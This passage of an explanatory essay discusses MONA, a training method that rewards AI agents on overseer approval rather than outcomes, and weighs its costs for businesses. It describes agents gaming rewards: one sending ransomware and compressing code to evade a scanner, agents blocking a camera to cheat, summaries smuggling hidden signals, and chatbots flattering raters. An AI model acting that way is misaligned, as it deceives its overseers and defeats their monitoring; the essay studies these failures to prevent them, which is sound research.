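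An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. Recognising a good plan is also easier than thinking of one.

In one example, an agent trained to make a profit with a computer discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm. Ordinary RL could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees a good reason to do so.

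Approval loses its value if it depends on the actual results of the agent's action. In the loan setting, the researchers tried scoring each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. Hidden signals of nationality returned, because the summaries now earned approval for swaying the copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high score. At the extreme, an overseer who scores an action after seeing its real result has recreated ordinary RL. Redwood Research's proposal to reward changes in a profit forecast falls in between, because a forecaster who revises the estimate after a week has already seen a week of results.

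### A follow-up with a learned overseer

Paying a person to judge every step of a long training run would be too expensive, so a practical version of MONA would need a model that imitates the overseer's judgments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such a model in the camera setting. The first two rows below come from data released with the original paper, and the last is the best of the new runs.

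| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

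Another weakness of the design is that the developer must already know what the cheating looks like. The learned approval is the predicted chance that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, minus the predicted chance that it belongs to the cheating behaviour. Training these predictors requires knowledge of the cheating, and MONA's main attraction is that it works without this knowledge.

No lab has publicly reported training a product's agent on approval alone. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend trying better monitoring first. The nearest common practice is training chatbots on raters' judgments of single replies, which also scores an action before its consequences occur. This does not prevent flattery, because a chatbot can flatter a rater within a single reply. Labs now combine such judgments with rewards for results, such as passed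 tests.

### What each would need in a business

Learning from long-run results requires many similar cases. Suppose monthly changes in people's resting heart rate have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, and better advice lowers the rate by 0.5. The sample-size rule from the shop example, with the variance of 25 in place of p(1 − p), gives 16 × 25/0.5², or 1,600 users per group. A company that sells fitness trackers could easily find enough users and have its answer in a month, but a single shop could not. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewarding a science agent according to the carbon dioxide in the air, but there is no second atmosphere to compare with ours.

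Training on approval avoids the wait for real-world outcomes, because an experienced shopkeeper can score an umbrella order the same afternoon. Giving every step its own score also avoids the credit-assignment problem. But the shopkeeper's time is expensive. A simulated year of running a vending business takes up to 6,000 messages, so judging one attempt at a minute per message could take 100 hours. A batch of 64 attempts could take 6,400 hours, which would cost $320,000 at $50 an hour. A company would have to hand most of the judging to a learned overseer, and Heath's runs don't show whether that would work.

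A company has a commercial reason, apart from safety, to train on approval when its judges are good and results are slow to arrive, as in ordering stock. When its judges are poor and results arrive quickly, as in choosing the wording of an advertisement, it has good reason to train on results instead. The choice is hardest for decisions that are both slow to play out and difficult to judge, such as which business to start. If Christiano is right that judging by results becomes more valuable as AI surpasses its reviewers, more and more work will fall into this group, and the disadvantage of using MONA will grow each year.

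A developer could also let results train the overseer instead of the agent. A shopkeeper who sees in December that the umbrellas didn't sell will judge next year's order better, and the agent will learn from that judgment. This brings back some of the risk, because if false invoices had raised profits without anyone noticing, the shopkeeper might come to approve of whatever preceded the rise. But the shopkeeper would need a reason to think the plan was good, and would have a year to ask where the money came from.
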